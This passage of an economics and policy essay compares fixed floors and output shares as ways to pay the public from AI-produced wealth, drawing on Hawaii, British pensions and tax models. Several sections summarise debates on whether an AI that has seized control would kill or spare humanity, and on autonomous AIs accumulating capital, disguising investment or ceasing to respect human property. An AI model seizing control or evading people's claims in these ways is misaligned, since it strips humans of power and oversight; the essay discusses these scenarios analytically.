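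The legislature defined revenue in Act 304 of 1990, and in 1993 the state paid roughly $130 million for the preceding years. The Office sued again in 1994, this time over income that included airport duty-free sales, hospital fees and rents from public housing. A trial judge ruled in its favour in 1996.

Federal law then undid the definition. Airports that take federal grants generally have to spend their revenue on the airports, and federal officials objected to Hawaii paying the Office from airport revenue. In 1997 Congress forgave about $28 million in past payments but banned any more. Act 304 had a clause cancelling the whole act if any part of it conflicted with federal law, so in *Office of Hawaiian Affairs v. State* (2001), the Hawaii Supreme Court held that the act was no longer in force. This brought back the 1980 wording, which judges had already found impossible to apply. The court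 said that the state still had a constitutional duty to Native Hawaiians, but that the legislature would have to decide how to meet it. The governor stopped payments to the Office, which resumed only in 2003, under a new governor.

In 2006 the legislature fixed the payment at $15.1 million a year "until further action", the same figure it had used as a two-year stopgap in 1997. While the percentage was in force, the payment grew with revenue unless the state passed a new law to stop it, but after the change the Office needed a new law to get any increase, and it waited 16 years for one.

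The Office counted about $394 million in receipts from the trust lands in the 2016 fiscal year. Twenty per cent of that is $79 million, but the Office received $15.1 million, or 3.8%. The state disputes which receipts belong in the total, so the true shortfall may be smaller. In 2022 the legislature raised the yearly sum to $21.5 million, slightly less than the $21.9 million needed to match the roughly 45% rise in US consumer prices since 2006.

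The Office has made other gains by persisting. In 2012 the state gave it land on the Honolulu waterfront valued at about $200 million to settle claims going back to 1978, and the 2022 law added $64 million for later years. The Office has its own budget, lawyers and elected trustees, which the Robinson nations did not have for most of their history. People with a claim on AI-produced wealth would benefit from a similar body to argue for them between elections, even if they had other ways to enforce the claim.

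The 20% is still in Hawaii's statutes, much as Alaska's dividend formula is still in state law while legislators pay a different amount. Hawaii's constitution protected the principle but left the legislature to set the percentage and the income it applies to. A percentage doesn't go out of date as a dollar amount does, so a drafter who wants a share to last could put the rate in the constitution, along with a list of the main kinds of income that count. The list would need a rule for income that nobody had foreseen, and if a ban removes one kind of income, the payment should fall only by that part.

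### When the claimants are most of the population

Native Hawaiians are a minority in Hawaii, and the Robinson beneficiaries are about one Canadian in a thousand. In both places, most voters would have paid for an increase and received none of it. The best reason to think that AI entitlements would fare better is that a payment to everyone should be much harder to neglect, at least while elections still decide what governments do.

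But governments can compensate a small group for past neglect far more easily than a whole population. If the payer underpaid everyone in the reference economy by $5,000 a year for 20 years, the arrears would come to $34 trillion, more than a year's output. Many of those people would also have died by then, like most of the people Canada underpaid.

Fast growth would also make delays in raising a fixed payment more harmful. Hawaii's legislature took 16 years to raise its fixed sum. Over that time, a $15,000 payment would fall from 17% of output to 11.5% if output grew by 2.5% a year, and to 1.8% if it grew by 15%. A review every ten or twenty years might be enough for a land treaty, but it would be much too slow for an economy growing that fast.

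A drafter can write the law so that delay no longer helps the payer. The statute could schedule a review every five years, require the payer to publish its accounts before each one, and name one treasury that owes the money. If the legislature passed nothing by the deadline, the payment would rise by the same percentage as output per person had over those five years. With 5% annual growth in output and a constant population, a $15,000 payment would rise to about $19,100 at the first review. Owners who wanted a smaller increase would have to win a vote for it.

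The Supreme Court of Canada's argument for discretion still has some force, because no formula can anticipate a war or an epidemic. The legislature should therefore be able to choose a different amount if it gives reasons that a court can review. It also has to decide how the default payment changes in a slump. If the payment fell automatically with output, claimants would need a new law to prevent the cut.

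## What each is worth in a vastly larger economy

If output in the reference economy grew a hundredfold at stable prices, the $15,000 floor would cost 0.17% of output. But people living on that $15,000 would have almost no say over the rest.

Suppose people save a tenth of what the floor pays them, while those who receive the rest of output invest 30% of it. At today's output, savings from the floor supply 6.4% of all new investment. If output grows a hundredfold, they supply about 0.06%, so the claimants own next to nothing of what the economy builds from then on. Under a 17% share the figure stays at 6.4%, which still leaves other people in control. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay, predicts something like the floor's outcome for all of humanity, with people living well on fairly meagre resources but losing power for good. Republican philosophers would object to that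 as domination. People who own so little also have little to bargain with when the payer wants to change the terms.

### What a constant standard of living buys

Even a floor indexed to prices may not buy things nobody can make more of, above all land. Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence explains why their price might rise so far. Barnett writes output as

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c,

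where L is labour (including AI workers), K is capital, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to one, so a second Earth with the same people and machines would double output. But investors can't add a second Earth. They can only add AI workers and machines to the land that exists, and each addition then produces less than the one before.

Suppose the exponents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the numbers of AI workers and machines each grow a thousandfold while technology doesn't change. Output rises about 500-fold. Since there are a thousand times as many workers, each worker's wage halves, while the rent on each hectare rises 500-fold. Technology that doubled output from the same inputs would restore the old wage, and Barnett thinks AI research could keep wages up this way for many years. It can't do so forever, because productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000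 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the shortage of labor pushed wages back up. AI workers remove that limit, since they need only energy and hardware. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence within a century at two in three. That figure is a guess, and Barnett stresses that people could still live well on dividends or welfare payments. Whether they do will depend partly on how the law sets those payments.

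Suppose a hectare of farmland feeds ten people, and solar panels and computers on the same hectare could earn $200,000 a year. Nobody will farm it unless a year's food for one person sells for at least $20,000, which is more than the whole $15,000 floor. If the statute ties the floor to the price of necessities, the payer must cover the difference, and food alone costs $6.8 trillion a year. If the statute ties the floor to an average of all prices, claimants may bear much of the extra cost.

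A share of output holds its value better than a floor when land becomes expensive. In Barnett's formula, land always earns the same fraction of output, so rents and the share rise together, and someone with a share can rent as much land after the boom as before it. Someone with the floor could rent only one five-hundredth as much as before. If land became the main limit on production and its fraction of output rose, even people with a share would be able to rent less land than before.

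A tax on land itself would then bring in more money just when people needed it. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, favours heavy taxes on resources in fixed supply, such as land, because taxing them can't reduce the supply. It would extend these taxes to radio spectrum and orbital slots for satellites. If land earned 10% of a $300 trillion economy, a tax that took all of it would raise about $88,000 per person. It is hard, though, to know which resources are really fixed. The known deposits of rare earth metals are, but prospectors can find more, and will stop looking if the state takes everything they find.

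More output doesn't make status goods easier to get. If a thousand flats overlook a park, the thousand highest bidders get them. When every bidder's income rises tenfold, rents probably rise about tenfold too. Someone whose share also grew tenfold and who couldn't afford a flat before still can't, because a share preserves people's position relative to other bidders without improving it. For someone on a fixed floor, the rent would then be about ten times as high relative to their income.

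Human attention may become a good of this kind. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, Imas describes an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When there was one copy, they offered much more for a human-made print than for an AI-made one. When there were 500 copies, offers for the human-made print dropped sharply, while offers for the AI-made print stayed the same. Buyers seem to have paid partly for a connection with the artist that few others could have. Claimants who can sell their time to rich people would gain from such tastes. A disabled person who needs a human carer would have to compete with those same rich people for the carer's time, and could not outbid them on $15,000.

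Trammell doubts that spending will shift mainly to human services, because people have invented new things to buy as they have grown richer. He suggests that a Mongolian of the distant past, unable to foresee these goods, might have expected much richer descendants to run out of uses for horses, yurts and yogurt and spend the rest of their money on singers. New goods would benefit the owners of machines more than someone living on a minimum floor, which covers only what people thought necessary when they last set it. A treatment that adds twenty healthy years might be cheap to make, but its seller could still price it for patients with ten times that person's income.

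### When a selfish payer would stop

A payer with no goodwill at all would compare the cost of paying with the cost of refusing. Call the second cost the sanction, meaning whatever the claimants can make the payer lose each year by striking, blocking roads, voting for confiscation or shutting down equipment. A purely selfish payer keeps paying as long as

payment < sanction.

Nobody knows how large the sanction would be, so the figures here only illustrate how the condition works. The table starts with a sanction of $10 trillion a year and shows what happens if it stays at that level or grows in step with output.

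| Yearly output | Floor costs | 17% share costs | Fixed sanction | Growing sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
| $59 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $10 trillion | $10 trillion | $20 trillion |
| $300 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $51 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
| $3,000 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $510 trillion | $10 trillion | $1,000 trillion |

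If the sanction is fixed, the share fails once output passes about $59 trillion, which takes 23 years at 3% growth and less than five at 15%. The floor survives at any level of output. If the sanction grows as fast as output, both the share and the floor last. If it grows with the square root of output, the share lasts until output reaches about $115 trillion.

A share can fail without dropping to zero. If the payer offered slightly less than $10 trillion (about $29,400 per person), the claimants would still have almost twice the floor. This favours the share if people can organise against a partial cut as well as against a total one. They probably can't, because a patient payer could make many cuts, each too small to provoke a general strike.

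The floor is also less safe than the table suggests. If the payer thinks the claimants have only an even chance of carrying out their threat, the expected loss from refusing falls from $10 trillion to $5 trillion, slightly less than the $5.1 trillion floor. People must also be able to repeat the sanction. Suppose they could destroy $10 trillion of data centres only once. At a discount rate of 4% a year, paying $5.1 trillion every year forever has a present value of $127.5 trillion, so the payer would accept the destruction instead. To avoid a single $10 trillion loss, it would be worth paying only about $400 billion a year, or $1,200 per person.

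The size of the sanction has depended on technology before. Trammell and Ho set out the argument that democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because it brought workers together in cities and made it worth teaching them to read, which also helped them to organise and strike. A strike by people whose work is worth little costs the payer little. The sanction grows with output only if it is attached to capital. If the public could switch off a third of all machines, as in an extreme scheme that Trammell and Ho describe, the sanction would grow as owners added machines, but it would stop growing in 2035 if the switches covered only machines built before then. Votes attached to a fixed fraction of company stock work in a similar way, though they need courts to enforce them.

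Someone other than the claimants could also impose the sanction. Trammell and Ho imagine a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which robot owners refuse to cooperate with any owner who doesn't make a yearly gift to everyone else. An owner who stopped giving would lose the benefits of trade with the others, and that loss would grow with the economy. But the arrangement would last only as long as the owners expected it of one another. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

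### Whether a cheap payment is a safe one

Most people do some things for others without being threatened, and they are more willing the less they have to give up. If a decent life for everyone costs a billionth of output, perhaps whoever controls the economy will pay for it voluntarily. AI researchers have argued for years about an extreme version of this case, in which an AI system has taken control of the world and no one can threaten it.

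Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no concern for people would destroy them. It would use the Sun's energy and also the far smaller amount available from life on Earth, as long as collecting the latter yielded more energy than it used. Soares added that people who had built one superintelligence might build a second, which could threaten the first.

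Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment that Soares should put numbers on this. By Christiano's estimate, an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI's growth, perhaps by a month, because industry growing at full speed would wreck the climate. A trillionth of humanity's resources today is about $100 a year. People would spend more than that to protect nature, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. So even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough for an AI to spare them, and Christiano could think of many ways an AI might come to have one.

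Soares answered that the post was only about an AI with no concern at all. He thought an AI was moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, but he did not expect this to save actual humans. An AI could replace humanity with an improved imitation, just as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it so that animals no longer suffered. He also thought that giving an AI a small but lasting concern for people was almost as hard as giving it the right values altogether.

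*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues that the size of the solar system would not give a superintelligence a reason to leave Earth alone. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that fraction of its energy to leave a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods company LVMH, is $77. Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it, because being able to spare the money gives him no reason to do so.

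Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could buy their sunlight by trading. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each wants thirty of both. Alone, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps thirty buns for fifteen hot dogs, they work 25 and 45. But the calculation assumes the Sylvanians stay where they are. If Freedonia could earn more from Sylvania's land than from its hot dogs, it would do better to take the land. Barnett makes the milder point that people may always find some work worth doing for an AI and still not earn enough to eat.

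Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's essay is about AI that doesn't care, and Christiano accepts that such an AI could kill everyone for the resources. They disagree about whether an AI that people trained would have some concern of the right kind. Christiano's reasoning about the resources involved is sound, but neither it nor the $77 example can settle that question. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book makes the same point in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* Eight billion people run on about 800 gigawatts, a trivial amount for an AI that harvests stars, but few people feed the nearest anthill, even though the sugar would cost them almost nothing.

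Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* takes a position between these two. It offers two rough guesses: there is an 85% chance that an AI in control would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about half of all people would die anyway. Some would die in the takeover itself. Others would die because AI systems were racing one another, and a delay that barely affected the whole economy could set one competitor far back. Companies face similar competition. A company that grows by 29% a year because it supports the public will be about a third smaller after 50 years than a rival that doesn't and grows by 30%. Even if all owners together could easily afford a payment, it may therefore still take a law to make each of them pay.

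Slight concern is also worth very little until the economy is enormous. If the controllers of a $300 trillion economy spent a millionth of it on other people, each person in the reference economy would get less than a dollar a year. A millionth of output would pay for the $15,000 floor only after output had grown 170,000-fold, which takes 126 years at 10% growth and 46 years at 30%. Christiano was writing about a civilisation that could use the resources of many stars, but people who lose their wages in 2040 would need the controllers to spend a much larger share of output on them.

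Human owners might be generous enough to fund the floor voluntarily. Americans give about 2% of national output to charity, and 2% of $300 trillion would more than cover it. But most of that giving now goes to churches, universities and other causes, and no one has a right to any of it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), a future in which a few oligarchs capture everything is a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty for all. That may understate the risk, since an economy can go through years of great inequality before it is rich enough for slight generosity to be enough.

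### Output that a share doesn't reach

A share of AI software income can dwindle because software earns a falling part of total income. A change in who owns capital can do the same to a share of a much broader base. Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual economy" in which AI systems control their own earnings and accumulate capital alongside people. Managers might hand over control because companies run by AI outcompete the rest. The AI might have legal personality, or act through people who sign on its behalf. If the AI's part of the economy keeps growing faster than the human part, people's fraction of capital tends towards zero, even if the AI never takes anything from them.

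Patel gives a reason the human and machine economies might separate. People buy things machines make, so money flows from the human economy to the machine economy. Machines don't buy things like coffee from a human barista, so little money flows back. The machine economy can then grow by selling to itself.

Suppose a law gives the public 17% of the output that people and their companies produce. That output starts at $27 trillion and grows by 3% a year. AI-owned capital produces another $3 trillion at first, and its output grows by 20% a year.

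| Years | AI-owned part of output | Payment under the law | Payment if the base were all output | Real share of all output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $13,500 | $15,000 | 15.3% |
| 10 | 34% | $18,100 | $27,400 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 84% | $28,300 | $171,400 | 2.8% |
| 40 | 98% | $44,000 | $2,249,000 | 0.3% |

The claimants may not notice what they are losing, because the payment rises every year and the statutory rate is still 17%. Inequality figures wouldn't reveal the loss either. Growiec and colleagues expect inequality among people to rise for a time and then possibly fall again, as the largest fortunes cease to belong to people. They also point out that, for a country's residents, income that goes to an autonomous AI is no different from income that goes to foreigners. The law should treat the two similarly, defining the base by where production happens or who buys the product, regardless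 of who the owner is.

This assumes that AI owners obey tax law. Two economies on one planet could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, and Growiec and colleagues consider an AI that stops respecting human property. Such an AI could set people's incomes at any level, including zero. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay on the idea that today's AI shares will one day be worth whole galaxies, calls it naive to expect property rights to survive such a change. If they don't, shares become worthless whether a public fund or a private investor holds them, and so does a statutory floor.

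Growth in the number of claimants can also reduce what a share pays each person. If output and the number of claimants both grow tenfold, a 17% share again pays $15,000 each, and the floor again costs 17% of output. At 1% a year, births alone would take 231 years to increase the number of claimants tenfold, but a change in the law could add claimants much faster. If a $300 trillion economy paid all 8 billion people now alive, the share would give each of them about $6,400, and the floor would cost 40% of output. Digital copies of people, which Redwood mentions as one way for an AI to keep humans in existence using few resources, could multiply faster still. A statute that counted every copy as a claimant would let one person become a thousand claimants, so it needs to specify whether a copy gets a new claim or a portion of the existing one.

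### How much of an AI economy to harvest

If AI systems own most capital and spend their income on aims of their own, taxes on wages or on people's spending will collect little of that income. Korinek and Lockwood ask at what rate people should then tax the AI systems' capital. They treat this capital as a growing stock from which people can take more now only by slowing its growth.

In the model, an AI entity owns all the capital, K. After a year, this becomes A × K, which includes the original capital and what it produced. The AI spends part of this on its own goals, the government takes a fraction τ of what is left and gives it to people, and the rest is next year's capital. The best τ can be derived from these assumptions.

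1. The AI gets logarithmic utility from its own spending. A tax makes saving less rewarding but also leaves the AI poorer in future, and with logarithms these two effects cancel. It therefore spends the same fraction of its resources whatever the tax rate. Let G be what remains of each unit of capital after this spending.
2. People receive τ × G × K this year, and next year's capital is (1 − τ) × G × K.
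3. After t years, the payment is τ × (1 − τ)^t × G^(t+1) × K₀, where K₀ is the capital at the start.
4. People also have logarithmic utility, and they give each year β times the weight of the year before. Adding up all future years, the part of their welfare that depends on the tax is ln τ / (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)². The first term is the gain from taking more each year, and the second is the loss from slower growth.
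5. This sum is largest when 1/τ = β / [(1 − β)(1 − τ)], which simplifies to **τ = 1 − β**.

The best tax rate is therefore the rate at which people discount the future, regardless of the AI's productivity or goals. Economists commonly put this discount rate at around 4% a year, so β is 0.96 and the tax is 4%.

A 4% tax is heavier than it sounds because it falls on the capital as well as on the income from it. Suppose the AI starts with $1,000 trillion and G is 1.2, so $1,200 trillion remains after its own spending. The tax takes $48 trillion, or about $141,000 for each person in the reference economy. That is 24% of the $200 trillion the capital would otherwise have gained. The remaining capital still grows by 15.2% a year, and the payment grows with it. A 17% tax on the same base would pay $600,000 each in the first year, but the capital would then shrink slightly every year. After ten years,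 the 4% tax would pay more.

The exact figure depends on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. If extra money loses value faster than that as people get richer, they should take more now, because they will be so much richer later. Korinek and Lockwood calculate a rate of about 11% under one standard assumption of this kind, with the same G of 1.2. If the capital doubled every year, their formula would give 31%. More patient people would take less now. A discount rate of 1% would cut the first payment from $141,000 to about $35,000, and people who gave future years the same weight as the present would keep postponing the payments.

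The result applies only to capital whose income no human spends. While people still own the machines and live on the proceeds, Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption, because a steady tax on spending doesn't discourage saving. They also apply the result to an AI system that a non-profit or a government runs for everyone's benefit. Such a system would have no goals of its own to pay for, and should hand out 4% of its resources each year and reinvest the rest. That payout rate is close to the 5% that Alaska now draws from its fund.

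The AI in the model never hides capital or refuses to pay. A real AI could describe its investment as spending on its own goals, which the model doesn't tax. The harvest is also a share of capital, so the amount the AI owes grows as its capital grows, and people could enforce it only with a sanction that grows too. If they could never impose a loss of more than $10 trillion a year, a selfish AI with $1,200 trillion would tolerate a tax of only about 0.8%, and a lower rate each year as its capital grew.

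## Combining a floor with a share

A legislature can promise both a floor and a share, as Britain has done with its state pension. Governments have raised the pension under several rules since the 1970s, so their effects can be compared. A pension that rises with prices is a floor, while one that rises with earnings works like a share, although its base is the average wage rather than national output.

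### The British state pension

From 1975 to 1979, governments had to raise the pension each year by earnings growth or inflation, whichever was higher, according to the charity Age UK. From 1980, the law required only that it keep up with prices. According to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, the weekly pension rose by 77% between November 1979 and April 1988, from £23.30 to £41.15, while prices rose by about 76% and average earnings by about 113%. If the pension had followed earnings, it would have reached almost £50.

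Pensioners kept their purchasing power but fell steadily behind workers. The full basic pension dropped from 26% of full-time average earnings in 1979 to 16% in 2008, according to the Pensions Policy Institute (2024). The price link also embarrassed the government in 2000, when inflation of 1.1% produced a rise of 75p a week. LCP's *Can the Chancellor escape his pensions triple lock* describes the anger that followed and the special £5 increase a year later. Campaigners had wanted an earnings link since 1980, and now there was also a case for a minimum rise.

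Under the "triple lock", introduced in 2011, the state pension goes up each year by earnings growth, inflation or 2.5%, whichever is highest. By 2023 the new state pension was worth 25% of mean full-time earnings, about the same share as the basic pension in 1980, according to an Institute for Fiscal Studies study reported in Actuarial Post's *Triple lock uncertainty for pension incomes and savers*.

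That comparison makes the triple lock look more effective than it has been. The new state pension, introduced in 2016, pays people who have retired since then a higher flat rate in place of the old basic pension and its earnings-related additions. The basic pension pays about three-quarters as much, so in 2023 it was worth roughly 19% of earnings. Curtice and Clegg (2026), in *What a ratchet!*, calculate that the basic pension is 11% higher than it would have been if it had risen in line with earnings since 2012.

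The triple lock did even less for the poorest pensioners. Curtice and Clegg credit a means-tested top-up, now called Pension Credit, with most of the 15.8-point fall in relative pensioner poverty between 1997–98 and 2011–12. Since then pensioner poverty has risen by 2.3 points, partly because more pensioners rent their homes.

The lock has also cost far more than planned. In *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025), the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's fiscal watchdog, estimates that it will cost £15.5 billion in 2029–30, about three times the £5.2 billion first expected. Officials had assumed that the lock would raise the pension by an average of 0.2 percentage points a year more than earnings. But earnings grew slowly and inflation was volatile, so inflation or the 2.5% minimum set the increase in eight of the first 13 years.

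In 2025 the OBR expected pension spending to rise from about 5% of output to 7.7% by the early 2070s. It projected 9.2% if earnings and inflation stayed as volatile as they have been since 2010, and 6.4% if they were as calm as in the two decades before that. By July 2026 the central projection had risen to about 9%, according to Actuarial Post's *State Pension spending to reach 9% of GDP by 2075*.

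### Why the highest yearly rise ratchets upwards

The triple lock is expensive in volatile times because it compares yearly changes. Suppose prices rise by 8% and earnings by 2% in one year, and the reverse happens the next year. Over the two years, prices and earnings both rise by 10.2%. But a pension that follows the higher figure each year rises by 8% twice, or 16.6% in total. The table repeats this pattern over four years, with everything starting at 100.

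| Year | Prices | Earnings | Pension that takes the higher yearly rise | Pension that takes the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108.0 | 102.0 | 108.0 | 108.0 |
| 2 | 110.2 | 110.2 | 116.6 | 110.2 |
| 3 | 119.0 | 112.4 | 126.0 | 119.0 |
| 4 | 121.4 | 121.4 | 136.0 | 121.4 |

After four years, the pension that takes the higher yearly rise is 12% above both prices and earnings. If the swings continued for 24 years, it would be almost twice as high as either, although prices and earnings would have grown by the same amount. The pension in the last column protects people in the years when prices outpace earnings, but it doesn't count the same growth twice.

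Something similar nearly happened during the pandemic. Measured earnings fell by 1% in the year to summer 2020, when millions of people were on furlough, and the pension rose by the minimum 2.5%. A year later most of them were back on full pay and earnings were up 8.3%. The lock would have raised the pension by 11% over two years in which earnings rose by 7%, so the government suspended the earnings link for a year.

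In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new rule that will apply from April 2030, as Self (2026), in *Burnham to change pension triple lock from 2030*, reports. Bell (2026), in *The Future of the Triple Lock*, gives the details for the government. The pension will rise each year by at least inflation or 2.5%, and by more if that is necessary to keep its 2029–30 value relative to earnings. If P is the pension, π inflation, W average earnings and s the pension's 2029–30 fraction of earnings, then

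P this year = max[P last year × (1 + max(π, 2.5%)), s × W],

where max means the larger of the two amounts. Earnings now enter the formula as a level. Bell expects this to save £15 billion a year by 2040 and £50 billion by 2050, in the money of those years. IFS (2026) estimates that keeping the old lock until 2050 would have cost about £20 billion a year in today's terms, but says the figure could reasonably be anywhere from £5 billion to £40 billion.

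With the 2.5% minimum, the pension would still ratchet up slightly against earnings. Over the four years in the table, it would reach 122.5 under the new rule, about 1% above earnings. Curtice and Clegg estimate that if a similar rule had applied since 2012, the pension would still be about 5% higher in 2030 than under a simple earnings link. The IFS's *What are the effects of the ‘triple lock’* (2025) recommends dropping the minimum and setting a target for the pension as a fraction of median earnings, with temporary protection when prices rise faster than earnings, much as Australia does.

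The Intergenerational Foundation, which campaigns for younger people, would eventually raise the pension by the average of inflation and earnings growth. This also avoids the ratchet, since the pension in the table would rise by 5% a year and end at 121.6. But in the first year, pensioners would get 5% more while prices rose by 8%. If earnings usually grew 1.5 points faster than prices, the pension would also lose about 0.75% a year relative to earnings, a weakness it would share with Germany's mixed index.

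Removing a ratchet is politically difficult even when the payment keeps rising. Sharon Graham, the leader of the Unite union, said scrapping the lock would be "electoral suicide", and Burnham put off the change until after the next election and promised a national care service in return. The old rule still applies for now, and the pension will rise by 3.9% in April 2027, compared with 3.5% for most working-age benefits (McFadden, 2026, *Statutory review of state pension and benefit rates*).

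The British formula has two features that a drafter of an AI entitlement shouldn't copy. One is its link to earnings. In a box in its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* series, the OBR considers how AI could reduce labour's share of national income. A payment tied to earnings would then shrink relative to national income too. Suppose output in the reference economy grew tenfold over 24 years while wages and prices stood still. The triple lock would raise a $15,000 payment by 2.5% a year to about $27,000, but its cost would fall from 17% of output to 3.1%.

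A guarantee that no payment will ever buy less than last year's could leave the payer owing more than the economy produces. If output grew tenfold from $30 trillion and a 17% share paid everyone $150,000, a crash back to $30 trillion would leave the payer owing $51 trillion. The floor should therefore protect the original $15,000, adjusted for prices, and allow any payment above that to fall.

### Four combinations in the reference economy

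As before, N is the number of claimants, F the floor per person, Y output and s the share. The four combinations are:

- **The larger of a floor and a share.** Each person receives max(F, s × Y / N).
- **A floor plus a smaller share.** Each person receives f + r × Y / N, where f is less than F and r is less than s.
- **A share with a reserve.** Each person receives s × Y / N, and in bad years the reserve adds F − s × Y / N until it runs out.
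- **A floor with first claim on a public wealth fund.** The fund pays out a fraction d of its value V. That money goes towards F × N before anything else, and the treasury owes max(0, F × N − d × V).

The table applies each to the reference economy at constant prices. Each cell gives the yearly payment per person, then the total cost to the payer, and then that cost as a percentage of output.

| Combination | Output × 0.7 | Output today | Output × 10 |
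|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of $15,000 and 17% of output | $15,000; $5.1 trillion (24.3%) | $15,000; $5.1 trillion (17%) | $150,000; $51 trillion (17%) |
| $10,000 plus 5.67% of output | $13,500; $4.6 trillion (21.9%) | $15,000; $5.1 trillion (17%) | $60,000; $20.4 trillion (6.8%) |
| 18% of output, with a full reserve | $15,000 for three years, then $11,100; $3.8 trillion (18%) | $15,900; $5.4 trillion (18%) | $158,800; $54 trillion (18%) |
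| $15,000 with first claim on a $7 trillion fund | $15,000; $5.1 trillion (24.3%) | $15,000; $5.1 trillion (17%) | $15,000; $5.1 trillion (1.7%) |

Claimants do at least as well under the first rule as they would under either promise alone, because the payer covers the shortfall in a slump and shares the gains in a boom. A payer would probably want a lower rate in return. With a 10% share, the payment after a tenfold boom would be about $88,200 per person, at a total cost of $30 trillion. But people would gain nothing from growth until output passed $51 trillion, which would take more than 21 years at 2.5% annual growth. Voters who had gone that long without gaining from the share might not object much if the legislature repealed it.

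Under the second rule, everyone gains from the first year of growth. At $51 trillion each person would receive $18,500, and the rule that pays the larger of $15,000 and a 10% share would pay more only once output passed about $78 trillion. In exchange, claimants accept $1,500 less in the slump. In the comparison with debt and equity, they hold some of each. The $10,000 is the cost of survival assumed in the test of mistaken forecasts, so people could still live on the payment however far output fell, as long as the payer could afford it.

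The reserve is the only one of the four that never takes a larger fraction of output in a slump, because the payer always hands over 18%. At first, claimants receive 17%, and the other 1%, or $300 billion a year, goes into the reserve until it holds $4 trillion. That takes about 13 years at today's output, ignoring interest, and afterwards claimants receive the full 18%. If output then falls to $21 trillion, each claimant receives $11,100 from the share and $3,900 from the reserve, which costs the reserve $1.3 trillion a year.

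If the slump came in the sixth year, the reserve would hold only $1.5 trillion, enough for about 14 months. The managers would also have to keep the money out of AI stock, or the reserve would shrink in the same crash it was meant to cover. The reserve would need the kind of constitutional protection that Alaska gives its fund's principal, since a legislature with a deficit will be tempted to spend $4 trillion set aside for a future slump.

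The last row uses the fund in Sanders's U.S. Senate bill. His summary of the bill suggests that the fund's wealth could eventually give everyone a decent standard of living if the companies keep growing. Giving the floor first claim on the payout would at least stop Congress from spending the money on other things while anyone was below the floor. But at today's values, a 5% payout would be $350 billion, and the treasury would have to supply the other $4.75 trillion. If the fund grew tenfold with output, it would supply $3.5 trillion and the treasury $1.6 trillion.

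The statute must specify who gets any money left over after the fund covers the whole floor. If the people receive it in equal parts, the floor becomes a combination of the first kind. If Congress decides who gets it, claimants have only a floor, however large the fund grows.

A floor also lets a drafter choose a riskier base for the share. A quarter of capital income, the base that Growiec and colleagues favour for a basic income, would pay only about $8,800 today if capital earns 40% of output. A claim to the larger of $15,000 and that quarter would therefore pay $15,000 for now. If output did not grow, the payment would start to rise once capital earned 68% of output.

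### The World Bank's poverty line

The World Bank already uses a formula of this kind to count the poor. Its societal poverty line, in dollars per person per day, is

max($3.00, $1.30 + 0.5 × median consumption).

These values have applied since June 2025 and are in 2021 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. Dean Jolliffe and Espen Prydz, the economists who developed the measure, based it on the poverty lines governments use, which tend to be higher in richer countries.

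In a country where the median person consumes $2 a day, the formula gives $2.30, so the $3.00 minimum applies. The line starts to rise once the median passes $3.40. At a median of $20 it is $11.30, and at $60 it is $31.30, or about $11,400 a year. The formula takes the larger of the $3.00 floor and a smaller floor plus a share of the median. Because it uses the current median, the line can fall again if the median falls.

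Using the median matters if AI income goes to a few people. If output and the median person's consumption both grew tenfold, a line of $31.30 would rise to $301.30. If the richest 1% kept all the growth, the line would stay at $31.30. This is reasonable for measuring poverty, since the line is supposed to reflect how ordinary people live. But someone who wants the public to own part of what AI produces needs a base that includes the income of the rich.

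The formula would also fail as a way to set payments in a society without wages, for the same reason as a floor set at 60% of median income. Suppose almost everyone lived on a payment of $15,000 a year, or about $41 a day, and the payer reset it to the poverty line each year. The next payment would be about $22 a day, then $12, then $7.40. After seven recalculations, the fixed part would stop the fall at $3.00 a day, or about $1,100 a year, a level meant for the world's poorest countries.

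### What a combination leaves unsolved

Combining a floor with a share doesn't create money in a slump. If output falls to $21 trillion, a payer that can raise at most 20% of it has only about $12,350 for each person. That is less than the amount promised under each of the first two combinations and the fund with a treasury guarantee. A full reserve would cover the difference for three years, but not if the fall in output were permanent.

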